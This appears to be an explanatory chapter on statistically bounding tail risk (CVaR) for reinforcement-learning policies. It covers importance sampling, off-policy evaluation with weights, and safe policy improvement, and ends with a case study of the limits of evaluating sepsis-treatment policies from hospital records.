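The engineer then computes a worst-case bound by moving a probability of $\varepsilon$ from the best outcomes to the lowest possible return and recalculating the CVaR. Thomas and Learned-Miller published this bound in 2019, and *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives it as a special case of a more general method.

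Suppose 10,000 simulated plays of option A in the 5% lottery include exactly 500 losses. Then $\varepsilon$ is 1.2%, and the lower bound on the 10% CVaR is −58, compared with an estimate of −45. If a loss of 1,000 is possible but did not occur in any run, the bound drops to −169. The engineer therefore has to know the worst possible return.

The bound loosens as $\alpha$ shrinks, because a probability of $\varepsilon$ makes up a larger part of a smaller tail. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\alpha$, the bound is the lowest possible return. To get a better bound than that, the engineer needs more than 15,000 runs at $\alpha=1\%$ and more than 1.5 million at $\alpha=0.1\%$.

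*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a tighter error bound for costs between 0 and 1, which depends on $\alpha N$, the number of runs in the tail. If the true CVaR is 0.2, then with 10,000 runs and 95% confidence it exceeds the estimate by at most 0.07 at $\alpha=5\%$ and 0.26 at $\alpha=0.5\%$. The simple bound allows an error of up to 0.24 in the first case and is useless in the second. However, the tighter bound depends on the true CVaR, which is unknown, so it is better for planning how many runs to simulate than for testing a policy directly.

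### Simulating rare failures more often

Greenberg and colleagues trained cautious policies by simulating hard conditions more often. The same technique, importance sampling, can greatly reduce the number of runs needed for a test. The tester weights each run by its true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator.

Suppose a dam fails if a normally distributed load is more than 3.72 standard deviations above its mean, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary simulation needs about a million runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value. If the engineer instead shifts the load distribution so that it is centred on the failure threshold, about half of the runs fail. Each failure is then weighted by the ratio of the load's original probability density to its new one, which is about 0.001 at the threshold. This method reaches the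 same accuracy with about 420 runs.

The engineer has to know which loads make the dam fail. If it also fails when the load is at least 3.72 standard deviations below the mean, the true failure probability is twice as high, but the altered simulator almost never produces such loads. The estimate would be half the true value, and its calculated error would still be small.

Splitting needs less knowledge of what causes failures. The engineer defines stages on the way to failure, such as rising water levels, and starts new runs from the states in which earlier runs reached each stage. If one run in ten reaches the next stage each time, four stages give a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, the standard error is about 20% of the estimate in the ideal case. With ordinary simulation, there is a 67% chance that the same 4,000 runs would produce no failures.

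All of these methods test the policy against the model, so the 95% confidence accounts only for chance variation in the simulated runs. If real storms are twice as frequent as simulated ones, a policy that fails only in storms fails twice as often as in the simulator, and this error can't be detected by running more simulations.

### Weighting logged runs

Records of real runs don't depend on a model, but they come from the behaviour policy $\beta$ instead of the new policy $\pi$. Off-policy evaluation corrects for the difference with weights. Under $\pi$, the probability of a complete run is

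$$\mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $\mu(s_0)$ is the probability of its starting state. Under $\beta$ it is the same product with $\beta$ in place of $\pi$. Dividing one by the other cancels everything that depends on the system, which leaves

$$\omega=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The average of any quantity under $\pi$ therefore equals the average of $\omega$ times that quantity over logged runs. The evaluator needs to know only how likely each policy was to take the recorded actions.

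When runs are long, a few of them can carry most of the total weight. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, while the new policy takes the first action 90% of the time. Each step multiplies a run's weight by 1.8 if the first action was taken and by 0.2 otherwise. With 10 steps and 1,000 logged runs, about 11 runs took the first action at least nine times, and they carry about 74% of the total weight. This includes about 35% from the one run that took the first action every time.

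The effective number of runs, $n$ divided by the average of $\omega^2$, is roughly how many runs of the new policy would give the same accuracy as $n$ logged runs.

| Steps | Highest possible weight | Effective runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 843 |
| 10 | 357 | 71 |
| 20 | 127,482 | 0.5 |

When runs last 20 steps, the new policy takes the first action at every step in 12% of its runs, but a log of 10,000 runs has only about a 1% chance of containing such a run.

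### Estimating the whole distribution from a log

Multiplying each logged return by its weight corrects the mean but not the tail. Suppose a log contains 1,000 choices in the 5% lottery, half of them for option A, and the new policy always chooses A. Of the 500 plays of A, 25 lost 100 and 475 won 10. Each play of A has a weight of 2, and each play of B has a weight of 0. The weighted returns are −200, 20 and 0. Their mean is 4.5, which is correct, but their 10% CVaR is −50, and the correct value is −45.

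Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply the weights to the probabilities instead. They estimate the chance of a return at or below $x$ as

$$\hat F(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,X_i\le x}\omega_i,$$

and compute any risk measure from this distribution. In the example, the 25 losses get a probability of $25\times2/1000=5\%$, and the CVaR is −45.

The method computes a confidence interval for $F$, the cumulative distribution of returns, at several chosen returns and joins these intervals into a band, using the fact that $F$ never decreases. The distribution in the band with the most probability on low returns gives a lower bound on CVaR. The bounds for the mean, variance, CVaR and other measures hold simultaneously because they all come from the same band. In simulations that included diabetes treatment, the bounds on variance and CVaR needed more data to tighten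 than those on the median. A version based on resampling the logged data gave much tighter bounds, but it doesn't guarantee the stated confidence level.

The method relies on three main assumptions:

- The log records how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action.
- The behaviour policy had a reasonable chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.
- The runs are independent, and the system has not changed since.

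Chandak and colleagues' method doesn't need a Markov model. If the distribution of returns may have shifted by up to a known amount since the log was made, they widen the band by that amount. Even a shift of one percentage point could move a fifth of the worst 5% of returns to the lowest possible value.

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Leqi and colleagues, 2021) shows how errors in the estimated distribution of returns affect the risk estimate for one-step decisions. If returns lie between 0 and $D$ and the estimated distribution is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the CVaR is off by at most $D\varepsilon/\alpha$. No such bound holds for VaR, because a tiny change in the distribution can make it jump.

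They also used a doubly robust estimator, which starts from a model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. If the model is accurate, the corrections are small and large weights distort the estimate less. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) extended the estimator to runs with many steps, using a recursion that updates the return threshold just as CVaR planners update the remaining distance.

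For pure weighting, they proved an error bound that, apart from constants and a smaller term, is the square root of the average of $\omega^2$ divided by $n$. They also proved that no estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case. In the 20-step example, getting this square root down to 1% takes about 200 million runs. A 1% error in the distribution can still change the 5% CVaR by up to a fifth of the range of returns.

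### Replacing a policy only when the data support it

Safe policy improvement uses a log of past runs to look for a better policy, and replaces the current policy only if the new one is very likely to be at least as good, or nearly as good. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, split the log in two. They use a fifth of the runs to find one candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on its mean return. They accept the candidate if the bound is at least as high as a chosen baseline, such as the current policy's mean return. Otherwise the program returns no policy. Because the program tests only one candidate on the second part of the log, it avoids the problem of testing 20 policies on the same runs, which makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance.

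The strictest version of the test uses the bound from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) and caps very large weighted returns. Because Thomas and colleagues scale returns so that none is negative, capping can only lower the estimated mean, which keeps the lower bound valid. At 95% confidence, this version found an improvement with 900 runs on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. Limiting how far the candidate could move from the initial policy reduced this to 400 runs.

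The 5% risk of accepting a worse policy applies to each round of improvement. The paper originally gave 10% as the limit on the total risk over any number of rounds, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to 5% times the number of rounds. After ten rounds, the chance that at least one accepted policy was worse than the baseline could therefore be as high as 50%.

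The test also protects only the mean, so with enough data a switch from option B to option A would pass. A robust planner would also approve this switch. An operator who cares about the tail could instead require a lower bound on the candidate's CVaR, using the band of Chandak and colleagues, but this would take more data.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method that counts how often each state–action pair appears in the logged data. If a pair appears fewer than $N$ times, the new policy takes that action in that state with the same probability as the current policy. The planner optimises the remaining choices in a model estimated from the same data.

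With probability at least $1-\eta$, the new policy's mean return is at most $\zeta$ below the old one's if

$$N=\frac{32\,V^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\eta},$$

where $V$ is the largest possible absolute return. The required data grow with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas the data needed for weighting can grow exponentially with the number of steps. But SPIBB needs a Markov model with a correct list of states, and the constants are enormous. One of its test problems was a grid with 25 states, 4 actions, returns between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.95$. To limit the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence, $N$ has to be about 33 million.

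In their experiments on this grid, Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 20. The formula then allows a loss of more than 100, so it guarantees nothing, but the results were still good. They generated 100,000 logs, learned a policy from each, and averaged the mean returns of the worst 1% of these policies. With ordinary planning on the estimated model, this average could be below the old policy's return even when the logs were large, because some actions appeared only once or twice. SPIBB was safe at this threshold. Laroche and colleagues call the average a 1% CVaR, but it measures the risk of drawing an unlucky log, not how bad the worst runs of any one policy are.

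Later work has reduced the data requirement. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) break every transition with many possible next states into a chain of two-way choices. They do this only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. The required count then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of roughly in proportion to it. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) gives a tighter bound when the behaviour policy visits only a small part of the model.

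### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, became a common test for policies learned from hospital records. Doctors treating it must repeatedly choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues published the best-known learned policy, the AI Clinician, in 2018 and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses it recommended. Other claims rest on estimated outcomes. For example, *A reinforcement learning-guided interpretable method for postoperative sepsis prediction* cites a fluid-dosing policy that was estimated to reduce the average SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, by 23.71%.

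*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson, Komorowski and colleagues, 2018) examines how far such evaluations can be trusted. It uses records of 19,275 intensive-care patients, divided into four-hour steps with 25 possible treatments at each step. The return was positive if the patient survived and negative otherwise.

Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option with hardly any data. The recommendations also depended on arbitrary choices. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters to serve as states. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment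 choices.

Importance weighting used very little of the data. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended, and the rest had a weight of zero. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were not typical. Even if they had been typical and had all survived, the 95% upper bound on mortality would be about 11%. The worst 5% of the 25 would be about one patient.

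One of the weighted estimators ranked a policy of never treating anyone highest. The estimator gave weight only to patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and these patients were less ill to begin with. The model-based estimate had less variance but was far too optimistic. It implied no deaths and an average stay of less than a day, whereas actual mortality was 21%.

The comparison between recommended and actual doses was also misleading. Mortality was lowest where the two matched, but Gottesman and colleagues got a similar curve for policies that recommended random treatment or no treatment. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends low doses seems to match the survivors. Low mortality among matching patients is therefore weak evidence that the AI Clinician's recommendations were good, though this doesn't prove they were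 bad.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend using hospital records to look for small changes to current practice, checking how many patients have a weight above zero, and asking clinicians to review the states and recommendations. Policies that recommend several treatments with different probabilities are also easier to evaluate, because they give more patients a weight above zero.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a 2019 simulation in which Oberst and Sontag confirmed that the estimates can be wrong. They hid patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. Weighting and a model learned from the data both gave optimistic estimates, but the policy did badly when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

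Researchers still evaluate new policies on old records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed a steroid-dosing policy from one database and validated it on another. Testing on a second database can show whether a policy depends on peculiarities of the first, but both contain only the outcomes of treatments that doctors chose. According to the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, learned sepsis policies need prospective evaluation before deployment.

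A randomised trial avoids the weights because some patients actually receive the recommended treatment. But a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 21% to 19% needs about 6,300 patients in each group. Even if a rare harm never occurred among the 6,300 patients treated under the new policy, its probability could still be as high as 1 in 2,100.
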